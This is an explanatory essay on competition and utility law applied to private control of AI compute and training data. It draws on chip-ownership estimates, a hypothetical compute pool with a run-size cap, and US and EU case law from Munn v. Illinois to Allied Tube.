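# When outside review should apply to private control of AI compute and training data

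## What is controlled, and what outside review means

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems need very large amounts of computing power (compute) and data to learn from. A few companies own most of the compute, and they own, license or control access to much of the data. They decide who may use these inputs, on what terms and for how large a project. Their decisions affect rival companies, users of AI products and people who never chose to use AI.

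Most of these decisions are private, like a landlord's choice of tenants. Outside review means a body the deciding companies do not control examines such a decision and can change it, block it or report on it publicly. Courts, competition authorities and safety regulators can do this. Review by a company's own ethics board, or by a consultant whose report stays confidential, does not count.

Courts and legislatures were deciding when private control should face such review long before AI. They worked out most of the available answers for grain warehouses, telephone networks and trade associations. The question became more pressing for AI in 2026, when leading developers began to propose joint limits on how fast they build more capable models.

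### Compute, data and shared infrastructure

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers. During training, chips process examples and repeatedly adjust those numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute to an engine and data to its fuel. After training, the developer runs copies of the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but answering enough users can also take a lot of compute in total.

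Compute has two measures that are easy to confuse. A training run uses a total number of operations (additions, multiplications and the like), while a cluster, a group of chips that work as a single system, has a speed in operations per second. Multiplying that speed by time gives the most operations the cluster can perform, so a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second for a million seconds (about twelve days) can perform at most 10^26. Real runs fall short of this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

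Chips are easier to withhold than published data. Whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Data can also be kept secret, but Sastry and colleagues point out that once it is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, so the owner must rely on copyright, contracts and criminal law. A developer refused by every supplier therefore has no chips, but it may still find another copy of a dataset. The exception is data that never leaves the company that collects it, such as search queries or purchase records.

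Most developers rent chips in large data centres run by cloud companies. The general cloud market is concentrated. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of it, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*. Developers also depend on online repositories, especially GitHub, which stores software code and belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

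### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs. It estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that they rent abroad.

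These estimates are in H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work. Epoch also attributes ownership informally, and outside investors own part of some of the data centres in the count. Most importantly, the 71% covers leading AI chips used for any purpose, including choosing advertisements, so it does not measure the share of compute suited to the largest training runs, which need many chips with fast links between them.

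Owning chips is also different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of their compute. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and lists the main owners of the chips.

| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
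| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order is uncertain. The gap between owners and users is clearer. The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, while Google alone owned around 5 million, most of which its AI laboratory did not use. Google rents some of the rest to other companies and uses some for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* tentatively reaches the same conclusion about compute worldwide.

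Two companies can therefore each have some control over a single site. The owner can decline to renew the lease, and the tenant decides what to train. In Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, owns Colossus 1, where Anthropic is also the listed user. A reviewer would need to look at both owners and developers to see who decides which companies get to train and who makes most decisions about the training itself.

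Ownership shares from the end of 2025 may also go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so recent purchases soon outweigh earlier ones. But the same five big owners made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI. That sum includes much besides chips, so it is only weak evidence that their share has held up.

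### Sole control, joint decisions and ties between companies

In the simplest case, a single company controls an input that others need. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Jack Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which sells other companies access to Bing's search results. Microsoft raised the price shortly after announcing that it would build OpenAI's models into Bing, and shortly before DuckDuckGo, a competitor that relies on Bing's results, released its own AI search product. It could do this without anyone else's agreement. The main questions in such a case are whether the customer can go elsewhere and whether the owner treats rivals worse than it treats itself.

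Several companies can control an input together even if none of them controls it alone. A developer looking for chips has four chances of a deal if four owners act independently, but only one if they have agreed on common terms. The agreement creates power that no member had before, so a reviewer has to examine the agreement and the members' combined market share. Testing each company's share separately could miss the problem.

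Joint decisions can also achieve things that competition prevents. Each of four developers might spend longer on safety testing if the other three did the same, but not alone, for fear of falling behind. Joint limits on AI are harder to judge than an ordinary agreement to raise prices, because they can protect the public or the companies, and may well protect both.

Investments and long supply contracts link companies more loosely, leaving them formally separate. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to put $10 billion of cash and cloud credits into OpenAI. In exchange, as Corrigan recounts, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, received an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models in its products and secured 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its money, then 49%. Microsoft thus supplied OpenAI's most expensive input and stood to collect much of its profit, although neither company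 bought the other and the two did not set common rules for the industry. OpenAI has since added other suppliers, including Oracle and CoreWeave.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A customer that large has bargaining power, so a developer can influence its supplier as well as the reverse. Finding out what each can require of the other usually means reading their contracts, most of which are confidential.

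### What starts a review, what decides it and what follows

Any system of review has to specify a trigger, a standard and a remedy. The trigger is the condition that starts the review. The standard is the test the reviewer applies to the decision, and the remedy is what the reviewer orders if the decision fails that test.

An executive order that US President Joe Biden issued in October 2023 had triggers but no standard for refusing a model. Developers had to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Sastry and colleagues note that no publicly known general-purpose model had crossed that threshold when they wrote, in early 2024. Owners of computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A company that reported an alarming test result had met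 its duty under these rules. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The usual example of a strong remedy is AT&T, the US telephone monopoly. In 1956, the company settled a federal antitrust case by agreeing to license all its patents, more than 7,800, without royalties and to stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Corrigan cites economists who found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose by 15%. This is good evidence that opening up a private stock of knowledge can work, but weaker evidence about chips, because many companies can use the same invention at once, while an hour of chip time given to one user is unavailable to others.

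A test that works well as a trigger for review often works badly as the standard a reviewer applies. The number of operations in a training run is easy to count, which makes it useful for deciding which companies to review, but a large run is not harmful just because it is large. "Harm to the public" is a sensible standard for a reviewer, but as a trigger it would leave companies guessing whether they had to notify anyone. A dispute about whether a test is "too strict" may be about its use as a trigger or as a standard, and the answer may differ between them.

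### Who bears the harm

A company that loses access to chips or data usually knows it. It can name the decision that hurt it, has money at stake, and can hire lawyers. Many competition law cases start this way.

A minority may have fewer ways to complain. Suppose a group of developers leaves a small language out of a shared training dataset. Its speakers get worse AI products than everyone else. They are identifiable, may already know one another, and can point to unequal treatment, but they may be too few, or too isolated from other groups, to win in ordinary politics. US constitutional lawyers speak of a "discrete and insular minority", a phrase from a 1938 Supreme Court footnote.

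Harm to a dispersed public is different because the people harmed may not know about it. AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept both off the market because it feared they would undermine its business. Millions of telephone customers went without these devices, and most had never heard of them, so they didn't know to complain.

People who know that a decision harms them may still have too little at stake to contest it. Suppose a decision costs 100 million people $10 a year each and earns four companies a total of $500 million a year. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but a person losing $10 a year has little reason to sue, while each company has an average of $125 million a year to defend. Even if the people who lose money are a majority of voters, they may have no organisation that represents them on the subject.

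Harm to competitors is an unreliable sign of harm to the public. A safety limit that keeps a careless newcomer out of the market hurts that company but may protect the public. If all the developers agreed to skip an expensive safety test, they would all benefit, so none would have a reason to report it.

### A hypothetical pool

All of these elements can occur in one arrangement. Take an invented case with the following facts:

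- Four AI developers together hold 70% of the compute suited to the largest training runs.
- They pool a cluster with a rated speed of 5×10^20 operations per second, along with a licensed dataset.
- The members vote on whether to admit anyone else.
- Any training run may use at most 5% of the cluster, for at most 60 days.

The cap allows a training run to use at most five per cent of the cluster, or 2.5×10^19 operations per second, for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. At full speed, that comes to roughly 1.3×10^26 operations. The largest known training run by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, nearly four times as many. The cluster could handle twenty runs of the maximum size at once.

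If the rated speed refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster equals about 250,000 H100 chips. That is a third of the capacity of Meta's Prometheus, the largest AI data centre in late May 2026, and just over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The 70% in the first fact instead covers everything suitable that the four members hold, most of which could lie outside the pool.

Several parties could have a grievance. A fifth developer might lose the vote on admission. Speakers of a language missing from the dataset might get poorer products. The cap might delay useful systems or make the public safer, and the public would find it hard to tell which.

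Some facts are deliberately left open. The members' reason for the cap could be safety, fair sharing of a scarce machine or a wish to avoid competing with one another. The dataset licence may or may not be exclusive, and an outsider may or may not be able to rent a comparable cluster elsewhere. The cap covers runs on the pooled cluster. If the members also promised to respect it on their own machines, the 5% rule would cover up to 70% of the compute that the largest runs need.

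## 1877 to 2025: private facilities that others must use

The first US cases on when a private owner must accept outside control were about prices, and cases about access came later. The leading early case came from Chicago's grain trade, where a few firms stood between western farmers and their buyers.

### Chicago's grain elevators

In the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way to the Atlantic coast. Riverside warehouses called elevators lifted the grain out of railway cars, stored it in bins and poured it into ships. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) records that Chicago had fourteen of these elevators in 1874, owned by about thirty people but controlled by nine firms. The firms agreed on storage charges each year and published them in the newspapers in January.

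An Illinois law of 1871 capped those charges and required each large warehouse to obtain a licence. Munn & Scott kept charging the agreed prices without a licence, and a court fined the firm. Its owners argued that the state had taken their property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

The Supreme Court upheld the cap. Chief Justice Morrison Waite quoted Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Hale's example was the only wharf in a port. Its owner could charge only a reasonable fee because ships had nowhere else to unload. Waite's own definition was broader, covering any property whose use was "of public consequence" and affected the community at large.

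Hale's wharf example depends on a lack of alternatives, while Waite's definition depends on how many people feel the effects. The elevators met both tests, so the Court did not have to choose between them. Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public also has an interest in housing, cloth and books, so Waite's reasoning would let a legislature fix the rent of every house. Field would have applied the phrase only to property that its owner had dedicated to public use or that came with some special privilege from the government.

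*Munn* allowed Illinois to limit charges but did not require it to. Waite told owners who feared abuse by legislatures to go to the polls and not to the courts. That advice was less useful to farmers outside Illinois, who also bore Chicago's charges but could not vote there, so they depended on Illinois farmers wanting the same limits.

### How the category lost its edges

For decades afterwards, judges used Hale's phrase to restrict legislatures. In *Tyson v. Banton* (1927), a case about a New York limit on the resale price of theatre tickets, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a legislature could not make a business "affected with a public interest" just by declaring it so. If the judges disagreed, the state could not fix the business's prices.

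The U.S. Supreme Court ended that restriction in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). In 1933 New York's Milk Control Board had set the shop price of milk at nine cents a quart, to stop price-cutting that had pushed farmers' income below their costs. Leo Nebbia, a grocer, sold milk for less. He argued that dairies were not public utilities, held no monopoly and needed no special grant from the state. The Court agreed with him on all three points but ruled against him by five votes to four.

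The Court wrote that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest. "Affected with a public interest" meant only that a state may control an industry if it has an adequate reason. The Court also played down the monopoly in *Munn*, noting that it had later upheld similar price controls in North Dakota, where some 600 elevators stood along a single railway and competed keenly.

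After *Nebbia* the test is close to circular, since an industry can be regulated whenever there is good reason to regulate it. This line of cases is unlikely to stop a legislature from capping the price of renting AI chips, but it would not help the legislature decide whether chips need regulating more than milk does.

### When competitors own the gateway together

Antitrust law is narrower, because a court applying it examines one particular arrangement. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unduly restrain trade, and it prohibits monopolisation and attempts to monopolise. In two of the leading cases under the Act, competitors jointly owned something that other competitors wanted to use.

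Twenty-four railway lines converged on St. Louis, but the Mississippi and steep hills made the city hard to enter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) describes how some of the railroads took over every practical way in. In 1889 six of them arranged for a new company to buy the main bridge, the union station and the tracks connecting them. Two rival crossings remained, a second bridge and a ferry company with its own rail yards. Congress had barred shareholders in other bridge companies from owning the second bridge, but it lifted the ban, and the terminal company gained control of both crossings. By the time the government sued, fourteen railroads owned the whole system, and any one of them could veto a new member.

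They had a respectable defence. A single system spared the city duplicate tracks, the company paid no dividends, and outsiders could apparently use its tracks at the same charges as members. The Court accepted that joint terminals could be very useful. It said that companies could ordinarily pool terminals for their exclusive use, since anyone left out could build others. Building others was impossible in St. Louis, and the ten or so outsiders had no enforceable right to their access and no say in how the company was run.

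The Court gave the railroads ninety days to submit a new agreement. The agreement had to let any existing or future railroad become a joint owner on equal terms, and let railroads that chose not to become owners use the terminals on nearly the same terms. The company also had to drop a discriminatory charge on shorter journeys and release its members from their promise to use only its facilities. If the railroads could not agree on such a plan, the lower court was to split the system back into three. A federal commission already had power over the company's rates, so the judges did not need to set rates themselves.

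The shared resource in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945) was news. The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws barred members from supplying non-members with AP's news or with the everyday local news they gathered themselves. A newspaper could join easily unless it competed with a member, in which case it needed that member's consent. Without consent, it had to win a majority vote, give up any exclusive news contracts and pay a fee, which exceeded $1.4 million for a new morning paper in New York.

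AP pointed out that other agencies sold news and that some papers managed without AP's. The Court refused to require that AP's news be indispensable. It was enough that the by-laws handicapped members' competitors and were meant to. The Court also denied that it was treating newspapers as public utilities. Under the order it approved, AP could still restrict admission, but members could no longer set conditions on admitting a competitor that published in the same city and at the same time of day. AP's by-laws also had to state that AP would not consider an applicant's effect on competition when deciding whether to admit it.

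The two rulings are hard to reconcile. In 1912 the Court said that an exclusive pool was ordinarily acceptable if outsiders could build their own, yet in 1945 it ruled against AP's pool even though competitors could buy news elsewhere. One difference is that AP's members had also agreed to withhold the news each gathered separately. By analogy, AI developers who kept a shared cluster to themselves might fall under the ordinary rule of 1912. If they also promised not to rent their own chips to outsiders, their arrangement would be much more like AP's.

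### What a single owner owes its rivals

MCI, a young long-distance telephone company, could carry calls between cities, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach homes and offices. AT&T refused some of the connections, and MCI sued. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court set out what a plaintiff must prove to get access to an "essential facility". Two US law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the four parts:

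1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. It is infeasible for a competitor to replicate the facility.
3. The competitor has been denied access.
4. It is feasible for the monopolist to provide access.

AT&T's local network fitted the list well because no newcomer could sensibly lay a second wire to every house, and AT&T could connect MCI's calls without much trouble. But the list omits price, even though an owner can effectively refuse access by charging too much. It also doesn't require the plaintiff to show that anyone else would gain.

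Phillip Areeda, a Harvard antitrust scholar, attacked the doctrine in a 1989 article whose title calls it an "epithet" in need of limiting principles. He argued that compulsory sharing should be exceptional, and that a court should order it only where it is likely to lower prices or increase output or innovation. A monopolist that must admit one rival may split its profits with that rival, leaving customers no better off. Areeda also thought that a court should never impose a duty it could not explain or adequately supervise, and that a regulator should handle access terms that need day-to-day attention.

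The US Supreme Court took up several of these doubts in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A New York law firm claimed that Verizon, the local telephone company, had given poor connections to the rival company that served the firm. The Court ruled for Verizon. It said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and, as Narechania and Sitaraman note, found no need to recognise or repudiate it. The Court reasoned that forced sharing might give the owner, the rival or both less incentive to invest. Sharing would also require judges to set prices and quantities, as planners do, and push competitors into negotiations that could lead to collusion. The Court added that a regulator could already order Verizon to share.

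The Court kept the St. Louis and AP rulings but distinguished them in a footnote, reasoning that competitors acting together pose a greater danger than one company acting alone. The remedy for a group refusal is also simpler, since a judge can order the group to admit an outsider on its existing terms without working out a fair price. Under US law, a cloud company that refuses on its own to rent chips to a start-up is therefore in a stronger position than four developers that refuse together.

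### The European rule, from newspaper vans to car screens

EU law puts more duties on a dominant company, but for access to a facility it began with a demanding test. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with under 4% of daily circulation. He wanted to pay for a place in the country's only nationwide home-delivery network, which belonged to Mediaprint, a much larger publisher. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal of this kind would be an abuse only if three things were true:

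- The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- The owner had no objective justification.
- The service was indispensable to the applicant's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could not show that Mediaprint's delivery network was indispensable. Readers could also get newspapers by post or from shops and kiosks, and it was not enough that *Der Standard* was too small to pay for its own delivery network. He would have had to show that a second network was not viable even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's. Because the test considers a competitor of the owner's size, it is especially hard for small companies to meet.

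The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 exempted a large group of cases from the test of whether access is indispensable. Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points, and Google declined to make it work with Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. Google argued that drivers could use the app on their phones, so access to the car screen was not indispensable.

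The Court of Justice held that access did not need to be indispensable. That requirement from *Bronner* applies to a facility that a dominant company developed solely for its own business. Google had built Android Auto intending to let other companies' apps run on it, and the Court saw less reason to protect an owner's freedom to exclude others from such a platform. A refusal could be an abuse if access would make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal was capable of harming competition. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. If the only obstacle was that nobody had yet written the necessary software, Google had to develop it within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate fee.

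Indispensability is therefore still required when an owner refuses outright to share a facility that it built and kept for its own use. A further exception applies where legislation already obliges the owner to give access, as the Court held in 2021 in a case about Slovak Telekom's local telephone lines.

This rule gives companies a reason not to share their facilities. A company keeps the protection of *Bronner* if it has never let outsiders in, but once it has admitted some, it may have to justify refusing the next. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the owner of a new AI cluster to keep it closed from the start.

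### Utility rules for AI

The courts in these cases were not considering AI, but Narechania and Sitaraman argue that cloud infrastructure, data and foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) cost too much for most businesses to duplicate, so critical parts of the industry could count as essential facilities. They do not want to rely on the doctrine, however, because antitrust cases take years, deal with one company at a time and come after the damage is done. A developer may also be reluctant to sue a supplier it depends on.

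They prefer rules that apply in advance, most of them taken from the regulation of railways, telephones and electricity. Public utility law typically requires a company to serve all comers, to treat them alike and to charge reasonable prices. Four of the proposals bear directly on compute and data:

- **Structural separation.** Cloud companies would have to stay out of the businesses that depend on the cloud, such as AI models and applications. The model is a 1906 law that stopped US railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake.
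- **Equal access.** Cloud companies could stay in those businesses but would have to serve every customer on the same published terms. Chip designers and manufacturers might have to do so while chips are scarce, as might companies that sell access to data.
- **Public options.** The government would run its own computing facilities and release datasets, as an alternative to the private ones.
- **Cooperatives.** The users of a facility would own and control it.

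Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce than equal access. A regulator can see whether a cloud company also sells AI models, but has to study contracts and technical priorities to find out whether the company favors its own models over a customer's. They would let cloud companies design chips for now, because combining the two businesses may bring benefits. They also suggest rules to make switching between cloud providers easier.

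Under this scheme, the rules apply to a company because of its place in a concentrated industry, so nobody has to prove a wrongful refusal first. Someone still has to decide which companies the rules cover, as the EU does when it designates large digital platforms as gatekeepers. Rules of this kind suit a dispersed public. When Illinois capped storage charges, a farmer who had never heard of Munn & Scott could benefit without hiring a lawyer.

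Cooperatives look less promising as a way to protect outsiders. AP was a cooperative, and the St. Louis terminals ran at cost for the railroads that used them. Joint ownership stopped the members from overcharging one another but gave them no reason to admit competitors, which is why both groups were taken to court. An AI cooperative would need an open admission rule from the start.

The usual objection, from *Trinko*, is that companies will build less if they have to share what they build. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the present market structure already discourages innovation. They cite economists' models of "kill zones", markets that investors avoid because they expect a dominant platform to crush any newcomer. They also credit the rapid growth of internet applications to separation and non-discrimination rules, which stopped the companies that carried internet traffic from favouring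 their own services.

This is a good answer about the companies that use chips, but the objection is about the companies that buy them. The answer and the objection could both be right, since equal access might produce more AI applications and fewer new data centres. The danger to investment is greater in an industry that is still building rapidly than it was in St. Louis, where the bridges already existed. How much greater probably depends on the rule. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent chips to outsiders, so a duty to offer equal terms would change their business less than a duty to share would change that of a company that keeps its clusters for itself. Price caps would threaten investment more directly for both kinds of company.

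If three developers each want a supplier's last 10,000 chips, a duty to treat them alike does not settle who gets them. A supplier that must serve every customer may also have to serve a reckless one. Narechania and Sitaraman raise the possibility of licensing all cloud users to keep out bad actors, but acknowledge that this could make it harder for new companies to start. A workable access rule for AI would therefore need to state when a supplier may refuse a customer.

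### A fifth developer outside the pool

Suppose the four members of the hypothetical pool vote to keep a fifth developer out. These tests apply only by analogy, but they show where the excluded developer's case is weak.

Under *MCI* the developer must first identify a monopolist, which would be difficult. The four members together hold 70% of the compute suited to the largest training runs. That share might be enough if it all belonged to one company, but US courts have been reluctant to add up the shares of separate companies to make a joint monopolist. The pooled cluster itself has only about 1% of the world's AI compute.

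Duplication is a bigger problem. At $40,000 a chip, the launch price that Narechania and Sitaraman give for Nvidia's H100, the equivalent of 250,000 chips would cost about $10 billion before buildings and power. But no member of the pool may use more than 5% of the cluster for one training run, so the outsider needs only 12,500 chips for 60 days, or 18 million chip-hours, to match a member's largest possible run. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost $54 million. A company at the frontier can probably find that much money, provided someone will rent it the chips. The argument becomes much stronger if the members control most of the suitable capacity and refuse to rent any of it.

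The dataset could matter more than the chips. If the pool's licence is exclusive and the material exists nowhere else, the developer cannot get the same data by spending more. The developer has no grounds to complain about access to the data if the owner will license it to anyone.

The developer can easily show denial, since the members voted against admitting it, and it has a good case that access is feasible. With the developer as a fifth member, each member would get four of the cluster's twenty simultaneous runs instead of five. The dataset could also be shared unless a licence forbids it.

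In Europe, the developer would first have to show that the pool or its members together hold a dominant position. Under *Bronner* it would then have to prove that a second cluster was not viable even for an operator of the pool's size. That would be very difficult, because in Epoch AI's estimates from December 2025, each of the five developers was using at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the pool's capacity. The developer would again have a stronger case over an exclusive dataset, but it would still have to show that exclusion was likely to end its ability to compete, and the members could try to justify the refusal, for example by pointing to poor security.

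The Android Auto rule would help the developer only if the members had built the cluster for outsiders as well as themselves. A clause letting them vote on new members is weak evidence of that. If they regularly sold spare computing time to other companies, the developer would no longer have to prove that the cluster was indispensable. It could instead argue that access would make its products more attractive and that the refusal was capable of harming competition. The members would then have to justify refusing the developer while serving other customers.

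The strongest US claim is probably the one against joint action. Under the St. Louis ruling, the members could ordinarily keep the cluster to themselves as long as others could build or rent a comparable one. Under the AP ruling, their reason for rejecting the developer matters. If they rejected it because it would take their customers, they did what AP's members had done, but the comparison is much weaker if they rejected it for failing a security test that every member had passed. A remedy based on the AP order could let the pool keep its admission standards, including such tests, but require it to apply them without regard to competition and bar members from setting special conditions for their own rivals.

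Admitting the fifth developer would give it a share of the cluster but leave the 5% limit in place, and the developer would then be bound by it too. If the members had extended the limit to their own machines, the newcomer might have to do the same, and the agreement would then cover more of the industry. Anyone who believed that the limit itself harmed the public would have to challenge the agreement rather than the vote on admission.

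## 1936 to 2025: when competitors make the rules for their industry

The 5% limit in the hypothetical pool would be an agreement among competitors about what each of them may do. One reason to let an industry write its own safety rules is that its members often know the dangers better than anyone else. But they can also profit from the rules, and the customers and bystanders whom a bad rule would harm have no vote on it.

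US antitrust law therefore restricts what competitors may agree to, even for a good purpose. If a government backs their rules, courts also ask whether a public official really made the decision. None of the leading cases concerned AI, so they apply to the pool only by analogy.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

In the 1930s small American refiners often had more gasoline than they could store and had to sell it at whatever price they could get. The major oil companies in the Midwest organised to buy up this "distress" gasoline before it could pull prices down. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc.* (1940) describes how the companies regularly worked out the size of the surplus, matched each seller with a buyer and paid the going market price. Prices rose across the region, and a jury convicted the companies of conspiracy.

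The companies argued that they had only removed a competitive evil and that the resulting prices were fairer. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, holding that price-fixing agreements are illegal per se, whatever their justification. It reasoned that if fairness were a defence, every price-fixing trial would become an inquiry into the proper price. A price that was fair when the companies fixed it could also become unfair later, with no official to adjust it. The Court added in a footnote that companies could be guilty of conspiring to fix prices even if they lacked the power to do so.

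Courts examine most agreements more fully. The text of the Sherman Act prohibits "every" contract in restraint of trade, but every contract restrains somebody. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how judges interpret this wording, starting with an English case from 1711. A man had sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise reduced competition for local customers, but a bakery is worth much less if the seller can open another one next door. The English court upheld the promise as reasonable.

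That is the origin of the rule of reason. A judge applying it studies the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, then decides whether the restraint promotes or suppresses competition.

A court chooses between the two rules by looking at what the agreement does on its face. If sellers simply agree on a price, the court applies the per se rule without studying the industry. If the restraint supports a legitimate deal or joint project, as the baker's promise supported the sale, the court applies the rule of reason. Under either rule, only the effect on competition counts, so defendants cannot win by showing that competition itself does harm. The Court acknowledged that the name "rule of reason" is misleading on this point.

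### Safe bridges and better-paid lawyers

The engineers' case tested that principle with a safety argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that barred its 69,000 members from discussing price until a client had chosen an engineer. The society said that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners, and that people might die as a result.

The trial judge never decided whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that there was no need to. The Court thought the argument helped the government's case, because the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees up. Congress had assumed that competition improves safety as well as price, since customers can choose between offers.

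This assumption is weaker when the danger falls on someone other than the customer. A client can weigh one engineer's safety record against another's price, but a pedestrian under the finished bridge has no such choice. The Court recognized this, and its examples of products that can injure the public included cars, drugs and aircraft parts. It concluded that there were too many such products for judges to start granting exemptions, and that an industry that wanted one should ask Congress, which had already partly exempted farm cooperatives, insurers and others from the Act.

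The ruling still allowed some ways to protect safety. A client may decide to ignore price, and an engineer may refuse to quote for a job before understanding it, because neither decision is an agreement among competitors. A profession may also adopt ethical rules that help competition, such as a narrow rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that this ban was far too broad, but he wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever justify a rule by benefits other than competition.

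The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had an even more sympathetic cause. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., took most of the court appointments to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. The mayor sympathised with their request for a raise but said there was no money. In September 1983 about 90% of these lawyers stopped taking new cases, and two weeks later the city raised the rate to $35.

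The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, brought a case, which its administrative judge wanted to dismiss on the ground that the boycott had done no harm. The Court held the boycott illegal even assuming that the old rates were unreasonably low, that higher pay had improved the defence of poor people and that the city would not have raised the rates otherwise. It also treated a joint refusal to work as a form of price-fixing, since sellers can raise a price either by agreeing on it or by agreeing to supply less.

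Because the lawyers' boycott was also a political protest, an appeals court had required proof that they had market power. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement by six votes to three. It had earlier protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county, but those residents wanted equal treatment and stood to make no money from the boycott, whereas the lawyers were sellers who wanted a higher price.

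The lawyers remained free to lobby the city together. Since a 1961 case about railways, US competitors have been able to campaign jointly for a law, even one meant to hurt their rivals. The lawyers broke the law by restricting supply themselves until they got what they wanted.

### A packed vote on electrical wiring

Some rules made by competitors are useful, such as common standards for plugs or fire safety, but it is hard to stop companies with a stake in the outcome from taking over the process. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities copy into law. In 1980 a manufacturer asked it to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Almost all conduit was steel at the time. One of the association's professional panels backed the proposal, but the proposal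 still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

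A jury found Allied Tube liable and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The jury also found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because the material might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

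Allied Tube claimed the legal protection for lobbying because governments were going to copy the code. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two. It said that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Most courts nevertheless judge standards under the rule of reason, because a good standard can help competition. The Court said this benefit depends on objective expert judgement and on procedures that keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Obeying the association's rules was no defence when the rules lacked such safeguards. The Court also noted that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face stricter treatment than those who only agree on one.

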